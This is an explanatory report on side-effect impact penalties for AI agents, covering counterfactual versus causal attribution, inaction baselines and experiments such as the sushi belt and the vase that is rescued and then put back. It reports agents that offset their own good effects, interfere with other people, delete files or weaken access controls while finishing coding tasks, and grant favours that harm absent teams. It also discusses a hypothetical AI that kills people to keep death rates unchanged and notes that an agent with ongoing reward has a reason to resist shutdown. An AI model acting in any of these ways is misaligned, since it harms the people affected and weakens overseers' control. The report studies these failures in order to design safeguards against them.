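# Counterfactual and causal definitions of side effects in impact measures for AI agents

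## Impact penalties, counterfactual dependence and causation

An impact measure is a rule for scoring how much an artificial agent has changed its environment. Designers use such measures mostly with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. They subtract the score from the reward to give the agent a reason to do its task without disturbing much else. The aim is to prevent side effects, which are changes the agent makes to its environment that its task does not require. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave the usual toy example on the podcast AXRP, in which an agent crossing a room breaks a vase in its direct path although it could have gone around it.

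A designer who wants to penalise side effects must decide which changes in the world to attribute to the agent. Under a counterfactual definition, a change is the agent's if it would not have occurred had the agent not acted as it did. Under a causal definition, a change is the agent's if one of its acts was an actual cause of it, even if the change would have occurred anyway. The two definitions agree in most situations, but they can differ when an outcome could have come about in more than one way, especially when the agent itself produced both the good and the harm.

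Side effects are no longer a problem only in imagined examples. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that write code and run commands on a computer, is about "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless task but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data along the way. Nobody attacked the agent or asked it for anything harmful, and the user may miss the damage because the finished task is reassuring.

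### Why designers penalise change instead of listing harms

If the vase were the only worry, the designer could attach a negative reward to breaking it. But in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the agent could cause many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that designers may not be able to foresee and penalise them all. A reward function that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to preserve the rest, so an agent that maximises it will cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in the task.

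The list also grows with the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagined a designer who adds "and don't kill anyone" to the goal of a powerful AI, then has to add a clause against imprisoning people, then one against reducing their happiness or their sense of liberty. They proposed replacing the list with a requirement that the AI have a low impact on the world in general. Such an AI would make a few more paperclips or filter a few more messages and otherwise do nothing disruptive.

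Penalizing change only makes sense if change is bad on average. The usual argument is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part would have to cover everything else that matters, including everything that should stay as it is, and a penalty on change is a rough substitute for it. They give the example of an agent controlling a chemical plant. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste the plant releases, the agent will look for the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and a slightly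 larger amount from another reaction would be harmless.

### The penalty and its parts

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the total reward that the agent receives at time step t as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the agent's action in that state, r is the task reward, and sₜ₊₁ is the actual next state. The baseline s′ₜ₊₁ is the state with which the designer compares sₜ₊₁ to measure impact. The deviation measure d gives the distance between these two states, and the scaling factor β sets the amount of task reward subtracted per unit of distance. The whole subtracted term is the impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, has the same form, but it also requires the task utility u to have an upper bound and the penalty R to have none, so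 that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact.

The measure d does not distinguish side effects from effects the task requires, and β determines how much reward is needed to outweigh the penalty for either. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose d counts breakages, β is 10, the agent loses 1 point of reward in time by walking round the vase, and an omelette earns 50 points. The agent walks round the vase because losing 1 point is better than a penalty of 10, and it breaks three eggs because the 50 points exceed the penalty of 30. A flat prohibition on irreversible change would have ruled out the omelette however much reward it earned.

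A good β is hard to find. One might start with a very large value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the useful range may be so narrow that a single step takes the agent from inaction to dangerous behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Even an effective penalty has a downside. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

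The designer can choose d and the baseline separately. Krakovna and colleagues tested three deviation measures, two of them built on reachability. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is a number between 0 and 1: it is 0 if the agent can never get from x to y, and with discounting it falls as the journey gets longer. (Precisely, it is the largest expected value of γᵣ to the power N that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γᵣ is a discount factor no greater than 1.)

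- Unreachability is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). It measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline.
- Relative reachability goes through every state s of the environment, takes the loss R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), counts gains as zero, and averages the results. It measures how many options have gone, compared with the baseline.
- Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues introduced, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions in place of single states. It averages the change, up or down, in the most reward the agent could collect under each of them.

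A known weakness of unreachability is that any irreversible act raises it to its maximum of 1, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The other two measures increase with the amount of damage.

### The sushi belt

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It fails as soon as anything other than the agent changes the world. Amodei and colleagues foresaw that an agent penalized for any distance from the starting state will resist all change, including natural processes and the actions of other people.

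Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time, to represent a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's moves, the belt carries a dish one square to the right, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and its task doesn't involve the food. Two routes to the goal take the same number of steps. One leaves the dish alone, and the other passes through the dish's square and knocks it off the belt.

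The researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and deviation measure. They tried eight values of β for each combination, kept the best, and averaged over 20 runs. They scored the results on a scale hidden from the agent, where 1 meant reaching the goal without touching the food and 0 meant taking the food away. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Once the diner has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, and it is penalised for this loss relative to the start of the episode. Pushing the dish off the belt saves the dish and reduces the penalty. The two routes are equally long, so even a small penalty determines which one the agent takes, which is why no value of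 β raised the score above 0. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference, meaning that the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop changes that it had no part in.

Unreachability avoided this problem only because the agent can never restore the exact starting state, with the dish back at its first square. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect which route the agent chooses. On AXRP, Krakovna described this as an artefact of the small environment.

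Changing the baseline fixes this. The initial inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats in both that state and the actual one, so there is no difference to penalize. All three deviation measures came close to the best possible score under this baseline, and also under the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The choice between the two baselines matters when an agent can engage in offsetting, which means undoing or balancing its own earlier effects. Offsetting does not arise in the sushi restaurant.

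Krakovna credits the comparison with inaction to Armstrong and Levinstein, whose paper bears the date 2015 although it appeared online in 2017. Amodei and colleagues had meanwhile sketched a similar idea, a comparison with a policy of acting "very passively". Armstrong and Levinstein's version is more literal than the later ones. Their alternative is a world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To make that alternative possible, they let the switch depend on a signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the arrival of the signal X and its failure ¬X. One of their measures describes the world by a very long list V of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and sets

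R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|,

the largest gap, over all possible values v of the list, between its probability if the AI is on and its probability if the AI is off.

Later researchers replaced the AI that was never on with one that is present but takes a "do nothing" action at every step, and they replaced conditional probabilities with a counterfactual. The two baselines differ because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. The change from conditional probabilities matters because the probability of an event given ¬X reflects whatever ¬X is evidence for, and a blocked signal is evidence about the state of the gas, for which the AI is not responsible. Armstrong and Levinstein noted in a footnote that anyone interested in the causal consequences of X might prefer a counterfactual supposition, but they kept conditional probability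 for simplicity. Current work largely follows the later approach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a no-action baseline as common in the side-effects literature. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risk of an agent's actions, treats an action as having side effects if it changes designated outside records or systems compared with a null action and the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change.

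### The but-for test and structural causal models

Krakovna said on AXRP that the sushi gets eaten in the world where the agent does nothing, and that any difference from that world "is considered to be caused by the agent". This working convention handles the restaurant example well, but it treats causing something as the same as making a difference to whether it happens. Philosophers of causation have long doubted that the two are the same.

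Under the but-for test used in law, A counts as a cause of B if B would not have come about without A, as Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Philosophers say in that case that B counterfactually depends on A. David Lewis published the best-known theory built on this idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he later revised it radically in response to doubts about preemption, where one cause produces an outcome and forestalls another that would have produced it. An inaction baseline applies the but-for test to the whole state of the world, with "the agent does nothing" as the alternative.

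To work out what would have happened, one needs a model that supports the question. A structural causal model consists of variables and of equations that say how each variable gets its value from others. Some variables are exogenous, which means that factors outside the model fix them. The equations determine the rest, the endogenous ones. Take the restaurant and reduce it to two endogenous variables. Let A be 1 if the agent takes the dish off the belt and 0 if it does not, and let E be 1 if the diner eats and 0 if not. An exogenous variable U stands for whatever in the agent's programming decides its route. The equations are

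A = U
E = 1 − A

If U = 1, the agent removes the dish and the diner doesn't eat, so A = 1 and E = 0. To find out what would have happened if the agent had left the dish, we intervene on A by replacing its equation with A = 0, keeping the equation for E, and solving again. This gives E = 1, so the diner would have eaten. The equations run only from cause to effect. If a waiter hands the diner another plate, this intervention sets E to 1 but leaves A at 1, because the diner's eating doesn't affect whether the agent removes the dish. Algebra allows E = 1 − A to be rewritten as A = 1 − E, but the second equation would be false as a causal description of this restaurant.

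### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Models of this kind can support two sorts of causal claim. Some claims describe a general tendency, such as "Robots that take food off belts leave diners hungry." Others are about a single occasion, such as "This robot's move left this diner hungry," and the cause in such a claim is called an actual cause. Penalizing an agent for what it has done requires a claim of the second sort.

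Halpern's 2015 paper gives the third version of a definition that he first developed with Judea Pearl. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), Liu and Belle call the Halpern–Pearl account perhaps the most popular modern formulation of actual causality. Under this definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, relative to a model M and a context u (the values of the exogenous variables), if three conditions hold.

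- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There are an alternative value x′ for X and a set W of variables, possibly empty, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept the values w that they actually had. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal. If X bundles several events together, no smaller bundle already satisfies the first two conditions.

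AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both actually occurred. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2, the main condition, is the but-for test, except that we may hold some of the actual circumstances fixed when asking what would have happened without the cause.

In the restaurant example, the permission makes no difference. The agent removed the dish and the diner did not eat, so AC1 holds. With W empty, setting A to 0 gives E = 1, so AC2 holds. The cause is a single event, so AC3 holds. Taking the dish is therefore both an actual cause and a but-for cause of the diner going hungry. Halpern proved, by choosing an empty W, that any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition.

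If the agent leaves the dish alone, the diner eats, but would not have eaten had the agent removed it. On their own, both the but-for test and Halpern's definition count the agent's restraint as a cause of the meal, because each allows any alternative value. An impact measure needs a fixed alternative, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) provides a way to include one. It defines what it means for X = x *rather than* X = x′ to cause one outcome rather than another. If x′ is inaction, an agent that never touched the belt has done the same as x′ with respect to the dish, so the meal is not its effect under either rule.

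The permission in AC2 matters when an outcome can come about by more than one path. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch at a fork, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and by the but-for test the flip did not cause the arrival. Suppose, though, that the model has one variable for "the train ran on the left track", another for "the train ran on the right track", and an equation by which the train arrives if it ran on either. If we hold the first variable at its actual value, no, and undo the flip, the train is on neither track and does not arrive, so the flip counts as an actual cause of the arrival. If the model instead has a single variable for which track the train took, no choice of W yields that result, and the flip is not a cause.

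At least for a single act with inaction as the fixed alternative, Halpern's definition assigns to the agent every effect that the but-for test does, and can assign more. The extra effects, however, can depend on which variables the designer chose to describe the situation. Halpern's remedy in the train example is to rank situations by how normal they are, and to set aside a verdict that rests on something as odd as a train that is on neither track with the switch set to the left. A designer who uses the causal rule in an impact measure has to supply that ranking, or at least a defensible choice of variables, as well as a prediction of what would happen under inaction. Halpern concedes that he knows of no way to show convincingly that any definition is the right one, and supports his by showing that it handles the standard examples. Liu and Belle also report considerable disagreement in the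 field, because there are examples that favour each rival account.

### How writers use the words, and why a cause need not be at fault

Writers on impact measures use "counterfactual" and "causal" in different ways. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) treats comparisons about past events as counterfactual reasoning and comparisons about future events as causal reasoning, so under its definitions an agent that asks what will follow if it stops acting now is not using counterfactuals. In philosophy, Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes dependence, in which one event would not have happened but for another, from production, in which one event helps bring about another. Hall counts both as causation, while some other philosophers use "cause" only for physical production.

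In this report, a counterfactual definition compares the outcome of an agent's act, past or future, with what would have happened without it. A causal definition asks whether the act is an actual cause in Halpern's sense, which includes omissions and prevention as well as pushes and collisions. Causal definitions also rely on counterfactuals, because condition AC2 in Halpern's definition is a statement about what would have happened. The two kinds of definition differ in what they hold fixed. The counterfactual definition lets the rest of the world, including backup causes, run as it would have without the act, while under AC2 parts of what actually happened can be held fixed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) divides formal definitions of harm by AI into causal and counterfactual accounts in much the same way.

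Neither rule determines who is to blame. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) treats causation as all-or-nothing, and responsibility and blame as matters of degree. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each supporter is less responsible for the result than if the vote had been 6 to 5. Blame also depends on what the person knew at the time.

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which an AI causes an election result but could hardly be blamed for it. The AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots and no biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast passes the but-for test, so by Halpern's theorem it is an actual cause of Alice's victory. But nobody could have predicted this effect, and many other trivial events could have decided such a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude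 that such an effect should not count as a high impact, and they look for measures of what could have been predicted beforehand. Their conclusion is about how much weight the effect deserves, which is a matter for the deviation measure and β, and not about whether the breakfast caused the result.

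## The vase that is rescued and then put back

A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break. The designer rewards an agent for taking the vase off the belt and adds an impact penalty that uses the initial inaction baseline. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, which carries it over the edge. Krakovna and colleagues designed this environment to demonstrate an undesirable kind of offsetting.

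In the baseline world the agent has done nothing since the start, so the vase breaks. After the rescue, the actual world differs from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty at every remaining step that the vase stays intact. The agent receives the reward only once, so after collecting it, the agent has nothing more to gain from an intact vase and can end the penalties by letting it break.

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the vase, if left alone, breaks at step 5. The agent can lift it at step 3 for a reward of 50. The agent loses 1 point after every step at which the vase's position or condition differs from the baseline. If the agent puts the vase back at step 4, the vase has lost two steps of travel and breaks at step 7, after which it matches the baseline again.

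| Course of action | Reward | Steps with a penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | 0 | none | 0 |
| Lift it and keep it off | 50 | 3 to 20 | 50 − 18 = 32 |
| Lift it and put it back | 50 | 3 to 6 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help. With a weight of β, keeping the vase off earns 50 − 18β and putting it back earns 50 − 4β, so putting it back is better for every positive β. Once β exceeds 12.5, putting it back also earns a negative total, so the agent leaves the vase alone. A larger reward doesn't help either, because the agent collects it in both cases.

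Lindner and colleagues point out that designers usually reward a state that signals the end of the task, such as the vase being off the belt, although they want the task done for its consequences, such as the vase staying whole. In all but the simplest tasks, designers can't assign a reward to every consequence, so most consequences have a reward of zero. A penalty on differences from the baseline then makes the total reward for those consequences negative, so the agent undoes them.

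### The experiment

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agent by tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and updates it after every move. Episodes lasted 20 steps, the reward for taking the vase off was 50, and there was no penalty for moving. The agent began by moving at random, did so less and less often over 9,000 episodes, and made no random moves in the last 1,000. The researchers tuned β and scored the results as in the sushi restaurant, again over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant that the vase stayed safe and 0 that it broke. They also gave the agent perfect predictions of what would happen if it did nothing, which a real robot would have to learn to make.

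The researchers combined each of three baselines (the starting state, initial inaction and stepwise inaction) with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. The last two are both averages of f(V(s′) − V(s)), where s′ is the baseline state and s is the actual state. For relative reachability, V is the reachability of some state; for attainable utility, it is the most reward the agent could collect under some reward function. The researchers ran both in a truncated version, f(v) = max(v, 0), which counts only losses, and an absolute version, f(v) = |v|, which also counts gains. They also varied whether reachability falls with distance (a discount factor of 0.99) or depends only on whether the agent can get there (a factor of 1). They left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learning did not converge, which left eight penalties for each baseline.

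All eight penalties kept the vase safe when the baseline was the starting state. The same baseline made the agent take sushi from a diner. In both environments, it gives the agent an incentive to stop the belt from causing an irreversible change, which happens to be the task in the vase environment. All eight penalties also succeeded with the stepwise inaction baseline, but results were mixed with the initial inaction baseline.

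| Deviation measure | Result with the initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Puts the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Keeps it off |
| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | Puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | Keeps it off |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Puts the vase back |
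| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | Sometimes keeps it off |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Puts the vase back |

Discounted unreachability and both discounted forms of relative reachability scored 0. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98, so in these runs the penalty caused the vase to break.

The discounted measures fail because the state with a broken vase is some distance from the state with a rescued one. If the agent needs four moves to get from the rescued state to the baseline state, the reachability R of the baseline is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, and its unreachability, 1 − R, is about 0.04. This penalty is tiny compared with a reward of 50, but the agent incurs it at every remaining step and can end it by breaking the vase.

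Without discounting, the distance doesn't matter. The agent can still reach the baseline state by putting the vase back, so unreachability is exactly 0. Truncated relative reachability is also 0, because the agent can reach every state from the rescued vase that it could reach from the broken one. The agent therefore has no penalty to offset. The absolute version still fails, because the agent can reach states with a whole vase that it could not reach from the baseline, and this version penalizes it for preserving those options. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the partial success of truncated attainable utility to convergence problems.

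The undiscounted truncated measures avoid offsetting, but they ignore every change that the agent could reverse, so a designer who also wants to discourage reversible disturbances has to use another measure. They also avoid offsetting only as long as the agent can still break the vase. If the agent handed the vase to an owner who locked it away permanently, the broken-vase states would become unreachable and the penalty would return.

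The researchers also tested unreachability's insensitivity to the amount of damage. They used an environment where the agent must push a box out of its way. A short route jams the box in a corner permanently, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Neither push is exactly reversible, and unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines. The other two measures came close to the best score.

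### Comparing each act with doing nothing

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this kind of offsetting. This baseline replaces only the agent's last action with inaction, so both outcomes being compared include everything the agent did earlier.

In the worked example, lifting the vase at step 3 incurs a 1-point penalty, because otherwise the vase would still be on the belt. At step 4 the baseline is a world in which the vase is already off the belt, so leaving it off adds no penalty and the total is 49. Putting it back adds another 1-point penalty and lowers the total to 48. The difference between the totals is small because the simple penalty used here covers only the moment when the vase goes back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues also compared inaction rollouts from the two states, so that their penalty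 covered the later breakage as well.

Turner and colleagues gave two reasons for the change: the agent should not be penalized repeatedly for one action, and doing nothing should never be penalized. They tested it in Offset, a version of the vase environment. The agent observed a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase, and the researchers subtracted 2 from a hidden score if it then put the vase back. The agents planned nine steps ahead with perfect models, and the penalty was based on attainable utility for 30 randomly generated reward functions. The agent with the stepwise baseline did not put the vase back. When the researchers changed only the baseline, to initial inaction, the agent put it back. An agent without an impact penalty also did not put the vase back.

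They also connected each baseline with an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline fits a world that is already well arranged when the agent arrives. The initial inaction baseline fits a world where the processes under way at the start will arrange things well, but in the vase environment one of those processes is the belt that destroys the vase. The stepwise inaction baseline fits a world where other people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent has done.

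Another way to stop the agent from putting the vase back is to keep the initial inaction baseline and change the reward, as Vika (2020) did in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. (Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum LessWrong.) If the agent earns a reward at every step while the vase is off the belt, the reward can outweigh the repeated penalty. Suppose it earns 3 points a step in the example. Keeping the vase off from step 3 to step 20 earns 54 points and loses 18, for a total of 36, while putting it back earns 3 and loses 4. The argument for this approach is that a designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but can reasonably be expected to say what the task is meant to achieve.

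Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Some tasks have no finished state, because the reward accumulates along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

Vika's other proposal keeps the reward unchanged and restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. In the example, the baseline after step 3 would be a world in which the vase is off the belt and the agent does nothing more. If the agent put the vase back at step 4, it would lose 1 point at each of the 17 remaining steps. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, because small rewards for progress would also restart the baseline.

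### The stepwise baseline in 2025 and 2026

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, used the stepwise baseline for the same reasons as Turner and colleagues. Their gridworlds come from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and it can smash vats that stand in its way. The side-effect penalty is

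(1/N) Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from action a in state s under the i-th of N random reward functions, and ∅ is doing nothing. It counts losses only.

In the simplest world, where no one is in the vat, the penalty raised the average share of vats left whole from 3.8% to 99.5%. When there was a person in the vat, the agent with only this penalty rescued them 0.3% of the time. The penalty is measured against what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the person would then stay trapped, so it gives no reason to help. Adding a bonus for improving the other person's prospects, also measured against inaction, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. The agent cannot mend a vat or put the person back in one, so these experiments do not test offsetting.

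Two of the 2026 papers apply the comparison to agents that act through software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* penalises each candidate action by how far several overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious default in the same state. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* compares one action at a time with a null action, and its examples of actions with side effects include both payments and refunds. A refund therefore does not cancel the payment before it, and an insurer would price the two separately.

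*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a different definition of "inaction". The paper ranks five goals for an assistant that people can correct and switch off, with a form of attainable utility fourth, just above the task itself. In the single-round version, inaction is an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is. On a moving belt, this baseline would differ from doing nothing, because the vase keeps moving when the agent does nothing. The agent would compare the new state with the state one step earlier, so the belt's movement would count as part of the agent's impact.

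### Acts and whole policies

In a comment under the LessWrong post, Vika wrote that a baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Vika argued that if nobody ever deploys an agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. That seems right for an agent that never ran, but the initial inaction baseline also filters out a vase breaking after the agent itself put it back on the belt.

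A small structural causal model shows why. Let L be 1 if the agent lifts the vase, P be 1 if it puts the vase back, and B be 1 if the vase breaks. The vase breaks if the agent never lifts it or if the agent puts it back:

B = 1 if L = 0 or P = 1, and otherwise B = 0

The agent lifts the vase and puts it back, and the vase breaks, so L, P and B are all 1. We remove the agent's policy (its whole course of action) by setting L and P to 0. B is still 1, because the vase would have broken anyway, so the breakage does not depend on the policy. We remove only the act of putting the vase back by setting P to 0 and leaving L at 1. B is then 0, so the breakage depends on that act. By Halpern's theorem about but-for causes, putting the vase back is an actual cause of the breakage.

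The counterfactual definition counts the breakage as the agent's effect if "had the agent not acted as it did" means "had the agent not put the vase back", but not if it means "had the agent never acted". Turner and colleagues' experiment supports the view that the choice of comparison matters here. They changed the agent's behaviour by switching from one counterfactual comparison to another, without using any definition of actual causation. In this case at least, the apparent dispute between counterfactual and causal definitions is mostly about whether to judge acts or policies.

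A penalty meant to guide the agent's choice at step 4 should compare the options that remain. The agent can still choose between a whole vase and a broken one, but it can no longer choose never to have been switched on. Judging the whole policy is reasonable for an owner who is deciding whether to switch the robot on. The vase breaks either way, so on this view the robot has failed at its task but hasn't harmed anything. I would accept that as an assessment of the robot's overall value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes this use of a baseline from its use in work on side effects, where it is a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not for evaluating performance.

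One difficulty with judging acts is deciding what counts as one act. Naiff and Goel considered an agent that chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps instead of a single action. Comparing that policy with inaction over the same period amounts to using an initial inaction baseline that starts now, so the agent again has an incentive to offset within the period. The same problem arises if one command starts a program that lifts the vase and lowers it again a moment later. The vase breaks with or without the command, so the stepwise baseline attributes no breakage to the command.

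Here a causal definition can give a different answer. Let C be 1 if the agent issues the command, F be 1 if the vase reaches the end of the belt on its first ride, and S be 1 if it reaches the end on a second ride. The equations are

F = 1 − C
S = C
B = 1 if F = 1 or S = 1, and otherwise B = 0

The actual values are C = 1, F = 0, S = 1 and B = 1. If we set C to 0, the first ride finishes and the vase still breaks, so the command fails the but-for test. But Halpern's definition lets us hold F at its actual value of 0 while we set C to 0. Then there is no second ride, the vase survives, and the command counts as an actual cause of the breakage. This is a case of preemption, because the command prevented the first ride from breaking the vase but caused a second ride that broke it.

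When the agent takes separate steps, the same model also counts the rescue as a cause of the breakage, because if we hold F at 0 and remove the lifting, the vase has no second ride and survives. This result and the one for the combined command both rely on an odd situation in which nobody lifts the vase, the belt keeps moving, and the vase never reaches the end. A designer could rule that situation out as abnormal, as Halpern does with the train that is on neither track, but then neither the rescue nor the combined command would count as a cause. To hold the agent responsible for the command, the designer would have to compare it with a command that lifts the vase and leaves it off the belt. The command is an ordinary but-for cause of the breakage under that comparison.

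When the agent's steps are separate, the causal definition does not change the verdict on putting the vase back. It can still change the verdict on a single act if something else was ready to break the vase at that moment. A designer who adopts it still needs a deviation measure. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, considers an AI that minimises the number of variables it causally affects. Even twitching a thumb has a minute gravitational effect on distant atoms, so a sufficiently detailed model would give every action the same maximum penalty, and the penalty would no longer influence what the AI does.

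### The patient who is cured and then killed

In the medical version of the vase problem, an agent cures a patient who would otherwise have died, then kills the patient to restore the expected death rate. The idea comes from the same Arbital article, in which an AI is asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI counts changes in the global death rate as impact, so after curing cancer it kills enough people to keep the annual figures constant. The article measures impact as the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's policy and the outcome of a policy of doing nothing, so it compares whole policies, as the initial inaction baseline does.

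The measure fails for different reasons in the two versions. Suppose the AI saves a hundred cancer patients and kills a hundred healthy people. The healthy people would have lived if the AI had done nothing, so even a comparison of whole policies attributes their deaths to the AI, unless the deviation measure counts only total deaths. With a single patient, tracking individuals doesn't help, because the same person dies with or without the AI. A more detailed measure would detect a difference in the date and manner of death, but the AI could reduce that difference by waiting to kill the patient until the day the disease would have.

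The stepwise baseline attributes the killing to the agent in both versions, because the victim would live if the agent did nothing when it was about to kill. The killing is also an actual cause of the death, for the same reason that putting the vase back is an actual cause of the breakage. Putting the vase back might be described as withdrawing help that the agent had given, which raises its own ethical questions, but killing a patient who is already cured is much more than withdrawing help.

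The penalty may be small even when the baseline correctly attributes the death to the agent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility protects the agent's own options, and a patient's death may make little difference to what the agent can achieve. That paper instead requires the agent to satisfy a constraint on harm to the recipient of its care before it pursues any other objective.

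## The rescuer who withdraws their own aid

An agent that has saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt can undo the rescue in two ways. If it is holding the vase in the air, it can open its gripper. If it has set the vase on a table, it can put it back on the belt. The vase breaks in both cases, as it would have if the agent had never helped. Yet many people would say that the agent stopped protecting the vase in the first case and broke it in the second.

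Philosophers discuss the human version of this contrast under the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Withdrawn aid is hard to classify because the rescuer acts, by moving a net or flipping a switch, while the danger comes from somewhere else. A designer may want to leave an agent free to stop helping if withdrawing aid only allows harm, but an impact penalty should cover the withdrawal if it causes harm.

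### Nets and respirators

McMahan (1993) compares pairs of cases in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*. In one pair, a person jumps from a burning building towards a free-standing net that a firefighter has placed below. In the first case, the jumper's enemy takes the net away while the firefighter's back is turned. In the second, the firefighter moves the net to another building to catch two other people. The jumper dies both times, but McMahan holds that the enemy kills the jumper and the firefighter lets the jumper die. He draws the same distinction for a patient on a respirator. An enemy who sneaks into the hospital and turns the machine off kills the patient, while a doctor who turns it off with official approval lets the patient die.

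These pairs are a problem for two simpler rules, as Woollard explains in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. Under Philippa Foot's rule, an agent does harm by starting or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to it, and allows harm by letting an existing sequence continue. On the usual reading, anyone who removes an obstacle merely lets the sequence continue, so even the enemy only allows the death. Warren Quinn's rule depends on whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. Moving a net is an action, so under this rule the firefighter kills rather than allows the death.

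Under McMahan's test, removing aid counts as letting someone die only if the remover supplied the aid and it either is not yet working or cannot keep working without further support from its provider. The firefighter who moves the net meets the test because the net has not yet caught anyone. The doctor who withdraws the respirator also meets it, because the respirator needs the hospital's continuing resources and McMahan allows a doctor to act on a provider's behalf. The two enemies fail because they supplied none of the aid. A firefighter who threw the jumper back into the fire after a safe landing would also fail, because that rescue was complete.

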